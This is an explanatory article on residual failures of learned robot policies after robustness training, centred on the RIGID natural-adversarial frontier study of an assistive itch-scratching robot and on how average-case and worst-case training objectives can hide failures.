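# Residual failures of robot policies after robustness training

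## Robot policies, training populations and residual failures

A robot policy is a learned rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. Developers often train a policy with varied simulated people, physical conditions or opponents so that the robot can cope with more than one situation. This robustness training tends to raise average performance, but some failures remain. These residual failures include some in everyday situations that a better policy would have handled.

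Residual failures matter most where a robot touches people. Assistive robots help people with limited movement to eat, wash, dress or scratch an itch, and a stray movement of the robot's arm can hurt them. These people also move and react, unlike boxes on a conveyor belt. In *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, He, Erickson and colleagues (2023) found that assistive policies still fail after training meant to make them robust.

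### The itch-scratching task

In the itch-scratching task, a seven-jointed Jaco robot arm mounted on a wheelchair has to bring a small tool to an itch somewhere on the seated person's right arm and scratch it gently. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) introduced the task as one of six in an open-source physics simulator, which *GenPHRI* (2026) still lists among the platforms for research on robotic caregiving.

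The policy is a small neural network that runs ten times a second. Its inputs are the position and orientation of the tool, the angles of the robot's joints, the force at the tool, and the positions of points on the person's body, such as the wrist, elbow and shoulder. It outputs seven numbers, each a change in the angle of one joint. The network's adjustable parameters determine which movement it produces for each observation.

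Reinforcement learning sets the policy network's parameters by trial and error. After every step, the simulator computes a reward, a single number that rises when the tool comes close to the itch, presses with less than 10 newtons (about the weight of a one-kilogram bag) and makes small scratching strokes. The reward can also fall, for instance when the tool moves too fast or pushes on the wrong part of the body. The network starts with random parameters and acts. The algorithm then works out which actions led to more reward than expected and shifts the parameters to make those actions more probable. The network acts again with the new parameters, and the cycle repeats.

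Erickson and colleagues trained a Jaco robot arm in simulation for 50,000 trials of 20 simulated seconds each, which took about two hours for itch scratching. Simulation is useful here because the same practice with a real person would take more than eleven days of unbroken contact with an arm that begins by moving at random. The trained Jaco succeeded in 54 of 100 trials with a simulated person who held still, and in 68 of 100 with one who had learned to help by moving their own arm.

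The 2023 study by He and colleagues simplified the task by limiting the itch to one of two points, the middle of the forearm or the middle of the upper arm. It also made the task harder because only the person knows which point itches, so the robot has to infer it from how the person moves. A trial lasts 100 steps and counts as a success once the robot has made meaningful contact for 25 of them. This rule measures only scratching, so the robot could hit the person's head during a successful trial. The original reward did not fully capture swinging and unwanted contact, so the researchers added a penalty for touching the person anywhere other than the arms.

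Training had two stages. In the first, a simulated person and a robot trained together on a shared reward until they found a way to cooperate. In the second, the simulated person was frozen, and a robot policy was trained to do as well as possible with that one partner. The resulting policies succeeded almost every time, but this result covers only a single simulated person whose habits never change.

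### Training populations and their coverage

A training population is the set of simulated people, physical conditions or adversaries that developers use to train a policy. The frozen partner just described is a population of one. Developers enlarge the population in different ways, depending on what they expect to vary.

The oldest form of robustness training in robotics is domain randomization, which varies physical conditions in simulation. No simulator matches the world exactly, so developers draw uncertain settings at random for each trial and train the policy to do well on average across them. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomization, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomization, which varies quantities such as mass, joint friction and contact force. Domain randomization still helps current models. In *Grounding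 Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), policies trained on unvaried scenes did poorly both in unfamiliar simulated scenes and on real robots. Success was highest when background, lighting, table clutter, table height and camera position all varied at once.

Human partners are harder to vary because a simulated person is itself a policy that responds to the robot, with no obvious parameter for patience or stubbornness. In *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*, He, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) built a population for an itch-scratching task by varying the itch's location and the penalty on the simulated person's effort. Simulated people with a high penalty moved less and more steadily, and were more likely to hold the itchy spot out for the robot. Those with a low penalty swung their arms about and were more inclined to scratch the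 itch themselves. The researchers wrote that they never expected to capture human diversity perfectly.

Recent work simulates a much more varied population than a person who sits still. In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to help people stand up from a chair or to lift and carry them. The simulated care recipients differ in strength, body size, style of movement, starting posture and position, and the furniture differs in height. But body size takes only two values, the reference motions come from six participants, and the robot learns by imitating scripted runs from which the researchers had removed the failures.

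The remaining way to fill a population is with adversaries, which are learned policies whose reward rises when the robot does badly. Adversarial training means training a policy on the situations that one or more adversaries produce. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020), the adversary adds its own commands to those of a simulated walking or hopping robot, up to a quarter of the robot's own range. This approach is attractive because the adversary searches for harmful disturbances, so developers don't have to guess them.

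But a robot trained against a single adversary can learn behavior that fails when the adversary is gone. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary supplies a side wind. If the adversary settles on wind from the north, the robot learns to push north at every step. Once the wind stops, the robot keeps pushing and may topple. With several adversaries, some blowing from the north and others from the south, the robot has to learn a careful walk that keeps it upright in either wind.

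How well a training population prepares a robot depends on the population's coverage, which is the extent to which it contains, or lies close to, what the robot will meet in use. For example, the 2022 study by He and colleagues divided the surface of the two arms into four equal regions, trained the robot with people whose itch was in three of them, and tested it with people whose itch was in the fourth. The test people were out-of-distribution, meaning they were unlike anyone the training population would produce.

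A training population's coverage is always relative to a particular list of factors that vary. For example, a population could include people with itches on every square centimetre of both arms but nobody who flinches. One kind of population also cannot replace another. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that adversaries that only add to a robot's commands cannot imitate large changes in mass or friction, whatever strategy they use.

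### Two training objectives

Once there is a population, the developer has to decide what doing well with it means. Write $J(\pi, m)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in a trial with member $m$ of the population, where $m$ may be a friction setting, a person or an adversary. (In practice later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones.) Domain randomization looks for the policy with the best average:

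$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P}\,[\,J(\pi, m)\,]$$

Here $P$ gives the probability of drawing each member, and developers usually make all members equally likely. The same formula applies to a population of simulated people. A gain with any member raises the average in proportion to that member's probability, so a large improvement with four easy partners can offset a disastrous result with a fifth.

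The minimax objective looks for the policy whose worst result is best:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{m} \; J(\pi, m)$$

A worst-case objective scores the robot only on its result with the member of the population it does worst with, so improving with other members doesn't raise the score. Adversarial training approximates this objective by training an adversary to minimize the robot's score. If training reached a true equilibrium, the robot would be guaranteed at least that score against every adversary of the permitted kind. In practice, training alternates small adjustments to the robot and the adversary, and it can stop well short of equilibrium.

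Each objective can select an undesirable policy. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) shows this with two small payoff tables, in which 75 or more is a success and zero or less is a failure. In one table, a steady policy earns 75 in each of five situations, while each of five rivals earns 100 in four situations and 0 in the remaining one, for an average of 80. Training for the average therefore picks a rival that fails in one situation, whereas minimax would pick the steady policy, which never fails.

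The other table has two situations. One policy earns 0 in both. A second earns 100 in the first situation and −1 in the second, where no policy can succeed. Minimax selects the policy that earns 0 twice, because its worst score is better than −1, even though the other policy succeeds in the first situation. A similar problem arises when a minimax adversary designs the situations. In the maze tasks of Dennis and colleagues, such an adversary has every incentive to wall off the goal, and *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) reports that minimax adversaries generally tend to choose impossible cases.

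Training against several adversaries combines worst-case and average-case objectives. In the version by Vinitsky and colleagues, each adversary tries to minimize the robot's reward, while the robot maximizes its average reward over randomly drawn adversaries. A policy trained this way can score well on average and still lose to one of the adversaries.

### What counts as a residual failure

A residual failure is a failure that remains after robustness training, in a situation that is within the policy's intended use and in which a better policy would have succeeded.

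"Remains" excludes regressions, which are failures that the old policy avoided and the robustness training itself introduced. Researchers who study the same effect in image classifiers call it negative flips, meaning inputs that an old model classified correctly and its replacement gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of one classifier, trained on the same images from different random starting points. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would introduce new errors on about 5% of images without improving accuracy. Retraining alone can thus change which inputs a model gets wrong, and there is little reason to expect robot policies to be exempt. Robustness can regress too. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine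 Learning Model Updates* (2024) deals with inputs that an updated model still classifies correctly but on which it no longer withstands attack.

The requirement that a better policy would have succeeded excludes unwinnable cases. In an example on the project page of *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, an adversarial simulated person learns to hide the itchy arm, so the robot cannot reach it and the task fails. The researchers call this failure acceptable because ordinary users are unlikely to behave that way and safety measures can deal with it. A more basic reason to set it aside is that no policy can scratch an arm that is out of reach. But whether a case is unwinnable depends on which outcome the developer had in mind. If the robot strikes the person in the chest while groping for the hidden arm, it could have avoided that failure by stopping, even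 though it could not have scratched the arm.

Regret gives this part of the definition a measurable form. The regret of a policy is the gap between the best reward any policy could have earned in a situation and the reward this policy did earn:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, m) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', m) - J(\pi, m)$$

Regret is close to zero when the arm is hidden, because every policy does badly, but it is large in a residual failure. The rival policy $\pi'$ should have the same body and sensors as the policy being tested, because a rival that knew in advance where the itch was would make impossible cases look winnable. Dennis and colleagues estimate regret by training a second agent in the same situations and subtracting the scores. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* notes that the best possible policy is generally unavailable, which weakens any such estimate. One success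 by another policy proves that a case was winnable, but no number of failures proves that it was impossible, since perhaps nobody has trained a good enough policy yet.

Finally, the failure has to occur within the robot's intended use. The intended users in the 2022 study by He and colleagues were people with partial use of their arms, as can happen with a spinal cord injury in the neck or with multiple sclerosis. A failure that occurs when a visitor wrestles with the robot for fun would not count. The developer decides what the intended use is, and has to do so before testing starts, because a developer who has seen the results could define it to exclude embarrassing failures.

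### A borderline case: the small jerk

The same project page describes a second failure, in addition to the hidden arm. When the simulated person jerks their arm slightly, the robot begins to flail and spin wildly. The researchers consider this failure catastrophic and in need of repair because such a jerk may well occur in daily life.

Applying the definition first requires settling whether a user's jerk falls within the robot's intended use. A jerk is unplanned and might seem to be the user's error, but the people who need this robot often have arms that move involuntarily. Assistive Gym (Erickson et al.) already includes such users. It models tremor as an offset of up to 20 degrees in a joint's target angle, which changes sign at every time step, and it also models weakness and limited range of motion. A developer who sells the arm to people with tremor therefore cannot treat a twitch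 as misuse. A large enough jerk becomes a blow that knocks the tool away, but no natural line separates the two, so the developer has to state a limit, in degrees or in speed, and take responsibility for every jerk below it.

A better policy exists. A small jerk leaves the itch within reach, so the robot should still be able to scratch it. Even if it couldn't, it would have avoided the spinning by holding still.

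The classification also depends on the policy's history. If the developer trained the policy with only one simulated partner, the spinning is an ordinary failure of an untested kind, and robustness training is the obvious next step. If the spinning persists after that training, it is a residual failure. If the earlier policy did not spin after the jerk but the retrained one does, it is a regression. The motion could look identical in all three cases, so the developer cannot distinguish them from a video of the failure and has to keep the old policy and test it with the same jerk.

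### Ten partner types

A made-up example shows how these categories relate. Suppose a developer tests the scratching robot with ten types of simulated partner, all within the intended use and equally common. For simplicity, the robot either always succeeds or always fails with each type. The first policy fails with types 8, 9 and 10. The developer retrains it, and the new policy fails with types 3 and 9.

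| Partner type | Before retraining | After retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 | succeeds | succeeds | unchanged |
| 3 | succeeds | fails | regression |
| 8, 10 | fails | succeeds | repaired |
| 9 | fails | fails | residual failure, if winnable |
| Mean success | 70% | 80% | up 10 points |

The mean rises from 70% to 80% because two repairs outweigh one regression. An evaluation that reports only the mean would show a modest improvement but not the regression or the continued failure on type 9, which failed both times and so doesn't affect the change in the mean. The worst case is still total failure, so the retraining achieved no improvement by the minimax standard.

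The new policy is worse than the old one for a user of type 3. The developer already knows that this failure was avoidable, since the old policy avoided it. To check whether the failure on type 9 was also avoidable, the developer can train a fresh policy with type 9 alone. If that policy succeeds, the failure is residual. If type 9 turns out to be the person who hides the arm, then 90% is the best mean any policy could reach, and the regression on type 3 is the only avoidable failure left.

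The check considers each type separately, but the robot has to serve all ten with one policy and does not know in advance who is in the chair. Suppose types 3 and 9 move identically for the first few seconds but need opposite responses during that time. A policy specialized for either type could succeed with it, but no single policy could succeed with both. Dennis and colleagues prove that training to minimize worst-case regret yields a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, but their proof assumes that one such policy exists and that there is a clear gap between success and failure. When no such policy exists, more training on the same ten types will only shift the failure between types 3 and 9. Fixing it requires a different kind of change, such as adding a sensor that tells the two people apart sooner.

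## Natural human motions that defeat robustified assistive robots

The hidden arm and the small jerk both make the scratching robot fail, but only the jerk gives a developer a reason to change the robot. In 2023, He and colleagues developed a way to measure this difference. Their study was the first clear statement of residual failures in assistive robots, because they also tested robustness-trained policies and found that motions their measure rated as fairly natural still defeated these policies.

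### Why a single perturbation limit misleads

Attacks on image classifiers usually allow any change to a picture below a fixed size, so that a viewer would not notice it. For an assistive robot, the equivalent lets an adversary alter the simulated person's movements by up to a fixed amount at every step. But the size of a change is a poor guide to whether a person would ever move that way. A series of tiny twitches, timed to exploit a quirk of the robot's network, stays within a tight limit even though nobody would move like that, so a robot could fail the test and still work well with real people. Someone who stretches, or lifts the whole arm to help, moves far from the usual posture. The robot may cope well with this, but a tight limit excludes such movements, so passing the test doesn't rule out a failure when someone stretches.

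A developer who limits how unnatural a motion may be, instead of how large, still has to choose the limit. If the limit is loose, the adversary can defeat almost any policy by hiding the arm, but if it is strict, the adversary can only repeat motions that the robot already handles. He et al. avoid this choice by searching for the most damaging motion at every level of naturalness and plotting the results as a curve.

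### Trading damage against naturalness

Write $J(\pi, h)$ for the reward that robot policy $\pi$ can expect with simulated person $h$, and $h_0$ for the reference person, who here is the frozen partner the robot trained with. A search with a fixed limit $\delta$ would look for the person who costs the robot the most reward while staying close to the reference:

$$\min_{h} \; J(\pi, h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(h \,\|\, h_0) \le \delta$$

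The divergence $D$ is zero when $h$ moves exactly like $h_0$ and grows as their motions become easier to tell apart. He and colleagues replace the limit with a price. The adversary may move as unnaturally as it likes, but each unit of divergence costs it $\lambda$:

$$\max_{h} \; \left[ -J(\pi, h) - \lambda \, D(h \,\|\, h_0) \right]$$

When $\lambda$ is zero, divergence costs nothing, and the adversary learns whatever ruins the task most thoroughly. When $\lambda$ is very large, the adversary does best by copying the reference person, and the robot succeeds. The interesting motions come from values in between. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the adversary has only three motions to choose from:

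| Motion | Robot's reward | Divergence | Best choice when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the arm | 0 | 10 | below 2.5 |
| Jerk the arm slightly | 20 | 2 | between 2.5 and 40 |
| Cooperate | 100 | 0 | above 40 |

A developer who tried only $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 100$ would see the hidden arm and the cooperative motion but miss the jerk.

A search that penalizes divergence can also miss some failures whatever the value of $\lambda$. If the jerk reduced the robot's reward only to 85, it would still be more natural than hiding the arm and more damaging than cooperating. But one of those two motions would score better at every value of $\lambda$, so a perfectly trained adversary would never choose the jerk. The search is therefore better suited to finding severe failures than moderate ones.

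### Measuring naturalness and damage

To estimate the divergence, He and colleagues use a discriminator, a second neural network that learns to tell the reference person's motions from the adversary's. The reference set is 40 recorded trials of the frozen partner with the robot, about ten minutes in total. Training pushes the discriminator's output towards −1 for these recordings and towards +1 for the adversary. Training alternates between updating the adversary to produce motions that hurt the robot's performance and escape detection, and updating the discriminator to detect them.

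Let $p_h(\tau)$ and $p_0(\tau)$ be the probabilities that the adversary and the reference person produce a motion $\tau$. A perfectly trained discriminator would output

$$d(\tau) = \frac{p_h(\tau) - p_0(\tau)}{p_h(\tau) + p_0(\tau)}$$

The discriminator outputs 0.5 for a motion that the adversary is three times as likely as the reference person to produce, and 0 for a motion that both are equally likely to produce. The average of the squared output over the adversary's motions serves as the divergence, so the penalty is zero only when the discriminator cannot distinguish the adversary from the reference person. On the plot, naturalness is the share of the adversary's motion that the discriminator attributes to the reference person. A naturalness of 0.6 can therefore describe someone who moves normally most of the time and oddly the rest.

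"Natural" here means only that a motion resembles those of one synthetic partner, which learned to move by maximizing a reward, without any recordings of real people. A real user with a stiff shoulder could score as unnatural because the synthetic partner's shoulder moves freely. Any strange habit of the synthetic partner also counts as natural. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is only as good as the synthetic people behind it and recommend recordings of real people as a remedy.

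The plot's other axis, adversarialness, is the robot's reward with its sign reversed and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They set the ends of the scale by performing ordinary and disruptive motions by hand in virtual reality, and they count any value beyond an end as equal to that end. Because the reward reflects both scratching and unwanted contact, a robot that freezes harmlessly and one that strikes the person can receive similar scores, so a developer has to watch the motions as well as read the plot.

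### The RIGID algorithm and the frontier

The search algorithm, RIGID (Robustness via Generative Natural-Adversarial Optimization), starts with values of $\lambda$ spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.00001 to 10. For each value, it trains an adversary and records its naturalness and adversarialness. As $\lambda$ rises, the adversary tends to switch suddenly from one kind of motion to another, as in the made-up example, and naturalness jumps. RIGID finds the two values of $\lambda$ between which naturalness changed the most and places the next round of values between them.

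He and colleagues ran three rounds, each with six values of $\lambda$ and three random seeds per value, for a total of 54 training runs per curve. Each run took 12 hours of processor time on one core, so one curve took 648 core hours, or about ten hours on a machine with 64 cores.

The outermost points form the natural-adversarial frontier. For each motion on this frontier, the search found no other that was both more natural and more damaging. A robust policy's frontier drops steeply, because the robot fails only when the person moves in a clearly unnatural way. A fragile policy's frontier stays high well into the natural range.

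The area under the curve (AUC) reduces the frontier to one number between 0 and 1, and lower is better. It gives every level of naturalness the same weight, so robots that fail in very different ways can get the same score. A robot that fails completely below a naturalness of 0.5 and never fails above it has an AUC of 0.5, and so does a robot that loses half its reward at every level. The first robot is better for people who move normally. He and colleagues recommend inspecting the whole curve, since an isolated motion can trigger unsafe behavior even in a robot with a low AUC.

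A low area can also result from a poor search. If an adversary trains badly and misses a damaging motion, that motion adds nothing to the area, so the curve comes out lower and the robot looks more robust than it is. The researchers note that the optimization is random and imperfect, and that they can only approximate the frontier. The error mostly overstates the robot's robustness.

### Four policies compared

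The researchers first tested robots trained with "vanilla" reinforcement learning, meaning ordinary training with the one frozen partner. These robots almost always succeeded with that partner, but RIGID found many failures at naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8, where the discriminator classified roughly half or more of the adversary's motion as the reference person's.

He and colleagues then computed frontiers for three policies with more varied training. For the three-partner policy, one robot first learned to cooperate with three simulated people initialized with different random parameters, and a new robot policy then trained with all three. Czempin and Gleave had earlier tested this kind of population training in games. PALM, from the 2022 study by He and colleagues, learns to summarize a partner's recent movements in a short code that helps the policy adapt. It trained with a population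 whose itches could be anywhere on either arm.

The researchers made the remaining policy by repairing the vanilla robot. They hand-picked the adversaries that did it the most damage at naturalness scores between 0.2 and 0.8, then resumed its training with these adversaries at a rate of 15% alongside the original partner.

| Policy | Training population | AUC (lower is better) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
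| Vanilla | One frozen partner | 0.630 | 1.0 |
| Three-partner | Three frozen partners | 0.584 | 0.83 |
| PALM | Partners with itches anywhere on both arms | 0.668 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuned on failures | The original partner and adversaries from RIGID | 0.473 | 1.0 |

Training with three partners reduced the area by 7%, but the success rate fell to 83%. The vanilla robot had no failures, so if it faced the same partners in this test, all of the new failures are regressions.

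He and colleagues write that the existing robustness methods improve on vanilla training in AUC, and that PALM gains robustness but loses some performance. Their figures support this only for the three-partner policy. PALM did worse than vanilla on both measures, with a success rate five percentage points lower and an AUC 6% larger.

It is hard to know how reliable the smaller differences are, because the comparison gives a single figure for each method, and two vanilla policies that differed only in their random seeds produced visibly different curves. PALM's deficit of 0.038 might disappear with another seed, and so might the three-partner policy's advantage of 0.046. The fine-tuned policy's advantage of 0.157 is more than three times as large as either and less likely to be due to chance.

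The appendix shows failures of the vanilla policy and of the robustness methods, marking in red the body parts that the robot should not have touched. In some of these failures the robot hits the person's head, which readers cannot tell from the success rate. Head impacts are especially serious for the intended users, who may be unable to duck or push the arm away.

These contacts are residual failures if a better policy could have avoided them. The fine-tuned policy's results are some evidence that many were avoidable. It had the same task as the vanilla robot and started with the same parameters, but it lost less reward across the frontier and still succeeded with ordinary partners.

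### Scoring a repair with the search that guided it

The 0.473 score needs careful reading, because RIGID both supplied the failures used to repair the robot and scored the result. The score still tests more than whether the robot has memorized a few bad partners, because RIGID computes a frontier by training new adversaries against the policy under test. These adversaries could search for new weaknesses in the repaired robot, and they did less damage than the adversaries that had attacked the vanilla robot.

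But they came from the same search, with the same kind of discriminator and the same tradeoff between damage and naturalness. A type of motion that RIGID tends to overlook would be missing from both the fine-tuning data and the evaluation. The comparison also favors the fine-tuned policy because the three-partner and PALM policies had no access during training to the failures RIGID found. He and colleagues call the fine-tuned policy an oracle, meaning a benchmark that uses information other methods lack. Its score is better evidence of how much improvement is possible than of how safe the robot has become.

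A stricter test would retrain the robot on failures found by one search method and evaluate it with a different one. In other work, attacking retrained robots again has revealed new weaknesses similar to the old ones. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), for example, a four-legged robot retrained after leftward pushes made it fall was still vulnerable to rightward pushes.

The area of 0.473 averages lost reward over levels of naturalness, and nobody has measured how often real users move at each level, so it does not mean that the robot fails with 47% of people. Some of the area is also unavoidable, because at the unnatural end of the scale an adversary that hides its arm defeats every policy. Without an estimate of that unavoidable part, a developer cannot tell whether the remaining 0.473 consists mostly of unwinnable cases or residual failures.

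Plotting regret instead of lost reward would separate them, but that would require at least one more training run per adversary to find out how well another policy could have done.

### Trials in virtual reality

The researchers wanted the frontier to enclose every failure people can produce. They tested this with eight novices, who wore a headset and held a hand controller while a virtual robot scratched them. The novices first watched three successful trials and then had to move similarly in their own style. Then one of the researchers acted as an expert adversary and tried to make the robot collide with the person.

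All of these motions fell below the curves that RIGID had computed for two vanilla policies, meaning that for each human motion, RIGID had found one that was at least as natural and more damaging. He and colleagues add on their project page that the expert made the robot fail, but mostly with exaggerated, unnatural movements.

This is good evidence that the automated search finds failures more effectively than a person trying to break the robot by hand, but much weaker evidence that the frontier is exhaustive. People asked to copy a demonstration will mostly stay close to it, and the expert could try only the attacks that one person thought of. The fact that nine people produced no motion above the curve therefore doesn't establish that the frontier is exhaustive, although a single such motion would have refuted it.

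The search can also miss a failure that lies below the frontier. Suppose RIGID finds a damaging jerk of the elbow, and an equally natural shrug of the shoulder does slightly less damage. The frontier is still correct without the shrug, but the developer never sees the shrug and cannot train against it. This may matter little for measuring robustness, but it matters a great deal for repairing the robot, since the fix for the elbow may not help with the shoulder.

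He and colleagues also conclude that the frontier predicts how a policy will perform in deployment. The expert reported that the policy with the larger area was easier to break, because extending the arm sent the robot into an unstable spin. But a measure with no predictive value would rank two policies correctly half the time. Both robots were also virtual, so the trials could not show how people react to the touch of a real arm.

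### Ratings of naturalness and danger

Another study tested whether people agree with the discriminator about which motions are natural. Fifteen novices saw a reference motion next to two still images from motions with similar naturalness scores, one from a RIGID adversary and one from a virtual-reality user. They chose the image they thought better matched the reference and showed no large preference for either source.

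The result supports the score as a measure of posture. But still images do not show speed, which is much of what makes a movement jerky. An arm that snaps upward passes through the same postures as one that rises gently, so these raters had little chance of noticing the kind of motion that made the robot flail.

He and colleagues ran two smaller rating studies, each with five novices and 30 pairs of motions. In one, the motions in each pair were similarly natural but differed in adversarialness, and participants rated the more adversarial motion worse. The rating was a score for how much danger the robot caused minus a score for how well it scratched, so a robot that harmlessly missed the itch would also have received a worse rating. The result may therefore reflect poor scratching as well as danger. In the other study, the motions in each pair were similarly adversarial, and participants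 thought those with higher naturalness scores looked more like the reference.

All the naturalness ratings used the synthetic partner as the standard of comparison, so they support the discriminator as a measure of resemblance to that partner. They do not show whether someone with multiple sclerosis or a spinal cord injury would move in these ways. People with those conditions, or their caregivers, would be better placed to judge that.

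### What the naturalness score can miss

The discriminator scores each moment separately. If a person repeatedly offered and withdrew an arm throughout the trial, it could rate the motion as natural, because each posture is ordinary and only the sequence is odd. He et al. report that the failures they found mostly involve unusual states, and that a score covering longer stretches of time could reveal subtler failures of timing. They left this for later because such a score makes the adversary harder to train.

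The discriminator's inputs create a different problem. In their advice on applying the method to new tasks, the researchers list the robot's pose, velocity and contact force as the key features for scratching, and they define naturalness by those features. If the robot's own movement affects the score, a violent reaction by the robot can make the whole interaction look unnatural even when the person did nothing unusual. The search would then undervalue the failures it is meant to find, in which an ordinary human movement sets off an extreme response from the robot.

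He and colleagues also repeated the search with a different distance, maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average features of two sets of motions and needs no discriminator. It was worse at finding natural failures in some cases, but in others it found failures that the original search had missed. These missed failures are the most direct evidence that one run of RIGID does not find everything, and they come from the same policies used in the virtual-reality study. The researchers suggest combining several distance measures, which would also allow the stricter test of a repair described above.

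The study's task had only two possible itches, so the robot just had to choose between them based on the person's movement. A robot that must locate an itch anywhere on the arm can misread the person in more ways, so the real problem may be larger than the study measured. The method also requires an adversary that can learn, so it does not apply where learning is very difficult, for example because rewards are rare. In such a setting, the robot's curve would make it look more robust than it is because the adversary had failed to learn.

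### Other ways to keep an adversary plausible

Later researchers have also looked for plausible partners who defeat a policy, but several limit the adversary without a naturalness score. Osa and Harada (2024), in *Robustifying a Policy in Multi-Agent RL with Diverse Cooperative Behaviors*, restrict it to choosing among cooperative styles. In their feeding task, a simulated person learns many ways of bringing the head to the spoon, and two numbers determine which style is used. In half of the training trials, the algorithm picks the style it expects the robot to handle worst.

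A further test paired the robots with simulated people who had trained separately. With ordinary joint training, the average reward of a PR2 robot fell from 114.9 with its own partner to 47.0 with the unfamiliar ones. Training with randomly chosen styles raised the reward with unfamiliar partners to 87.8, whereas adding the adversarial choice gave 77.1. The adversarial choice scored 2 to 9 points higher than random choice with three other robots, but the results varied far more than that from run to run. Most of the improvement seems to have come from learning varied styles.

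*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) imposes a similar restriction. Its adversary searches for difficult partners inside a generative model, a network that produces simulated partners, and training leaves that model unchanged so that all of them remain cooperative. Both approaches rule out the hidden arm by construction, but they can find only failures that their simulated partners can cause. If no available style includes a jerking motion, the search will never reveal that such a motion is dangerous.

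A more principled restriction requires the adversary to be rational. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, accept an adversary only if its behavior would be the best possible response to at least one partner. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, they attacked a policy that scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself. The rational adversary cut the score to 4.6 by walking around the kitchen counterclockwise, because the policy relied on everyone moving clockwise. Walking counterclockwise works well with a partner who does the same, so the policy can learn something useful from the failure.

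For scratching, the rationality rule would exclude the hidden arm, because no robot scratches better when the arm is out of reach. But it would probably also exclude the jerk, since an involuntary movement is not a best response to anything. A naturalness score can allow the jerk as long as the rest of the motion looks ordinary. So rationality cannot replace naturalness for people with motor impairments, although it could reveal purposeful habits missing from the reference recordings.

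The amount of computation RIGID needs has become less of an obstacle. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong et al., 2025) rebuilds several assistive tasks, including scratching, to run on graphics processors, where a typical training run of 40 million steps takes about 20 minutes. The 54 runs behind one frontier used about 31 million steps in total, so it should now be practical to compute frontiers for many policies and seeds and measure how much the AUC varies by chance. However, the speed comes from simpler physics, with rigid bodies made of basic shapes, so some failures that depend on soft contact may not appear.

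Motion capture of real people would provide better reference data for judging naturalness. Ban and colleagues score simulated people against such recordings, using a discriminator that compares each state with the next. It receives only the person's movements, so erratic robot movements alone cannot make the person's motion look unnatural. In their task of helping someone stand up, simulated people trained only on the task reward had an average realism score of 0.003. Those also trained to match the recordings and vary their movements scored 0.384. A score of about 0.5 would mean that the discriminator could not tell them from real people.

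The reference partner in the 2023 study had learned from task reward alone. That partner may be less strange than the simulated people who scored 0.003, because scratching involves fewer joints than standing up, but the comparison is a reason to doubt that its motions are a good standard for real users. Ban and colleagues used realistic motion to train a robot but did not search for motions that defeat it. Their robot completed 95.7% of simulated attempts to help a person stand, and it is still unknown which natural motions would make it fail.

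## Why a better average can hide failures inside the training population

A success rate such as the 95.7% that Ban and colleagues' robot achieved does not show how the failures are spread among people. The robot may be acceptable for everyone if they all have the same small chance of a failed attempt, but if nearly all the failures happen to the same few people, it is useless to them, even if people like them were in its training population.

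### A common group and a rare one

Suppose a developer trains a scratching robot with simulated people, of whom 90% hold their arm steady and 10% have a tremor. With made-up numbers, policy A succeeds in 90% of trials with either group. Policy B succeeds in 99% of trials with steady people but only 30% with people who have a tremor. Their average success rates are:

$$\text{A: } 0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.90 = 0.900$$

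$$\text{B: } 0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.921$$

Training for the average therefore selects B, which fails in 7.9% of all trials, compared with 10% for A. But B fails in 70% of trials with people who have a tremor. Policy A's results show that most of these failures were avoidable, and the failures involve people who were included throughout the robot's training. The training itself worked correctly, because B is the better policy by the standard the developer chose.

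B gains 9 percentage points with steady people and loses 60 with people who have a tremor, so it has the higher average whenever they make up less than about 13% of the population. The developer sets this share, which may differ from the share among real users, by choosing how many simulated people of each kind to create.

### Poor performance across a range the robot trained on

A policy can also do badly inside its training population when all conditions are equally likely. Vinitsky and colleagues found this with Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward mainly for speed. For domain randomization, they multiplied friction by a random factor between 0.1 and 0.9 in each trial, and torso mass by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. They then tested the policy on combinations from the same ranges.

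The randomized policy earned an average reward of 3,864 over ten training runs. A policy trained only with normal friction and mass earned 5,659, even though its training never included the reduced friction. Domain randomization did help two other simulated robots in the same study, more than doubling the reward of a one-legged hopper and raising that of a four-legged robot by 6%.

In a heatmap of Half-Cheetah reward for each combination of friction and mass, the randomized policy did much better at low friction but earned much lower reward on average. Vinitsky and colleagues suspected that the averaged objective had let the policy specialize in part of the range. To test this, they repeated the training with friction factors between 0.5 and 1.5, and domain randomization became the most robust of the methods they compared. They also concluded that optimization difficulties were part of the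 cause, meaning that the training algorithm had failed to find a good policy.

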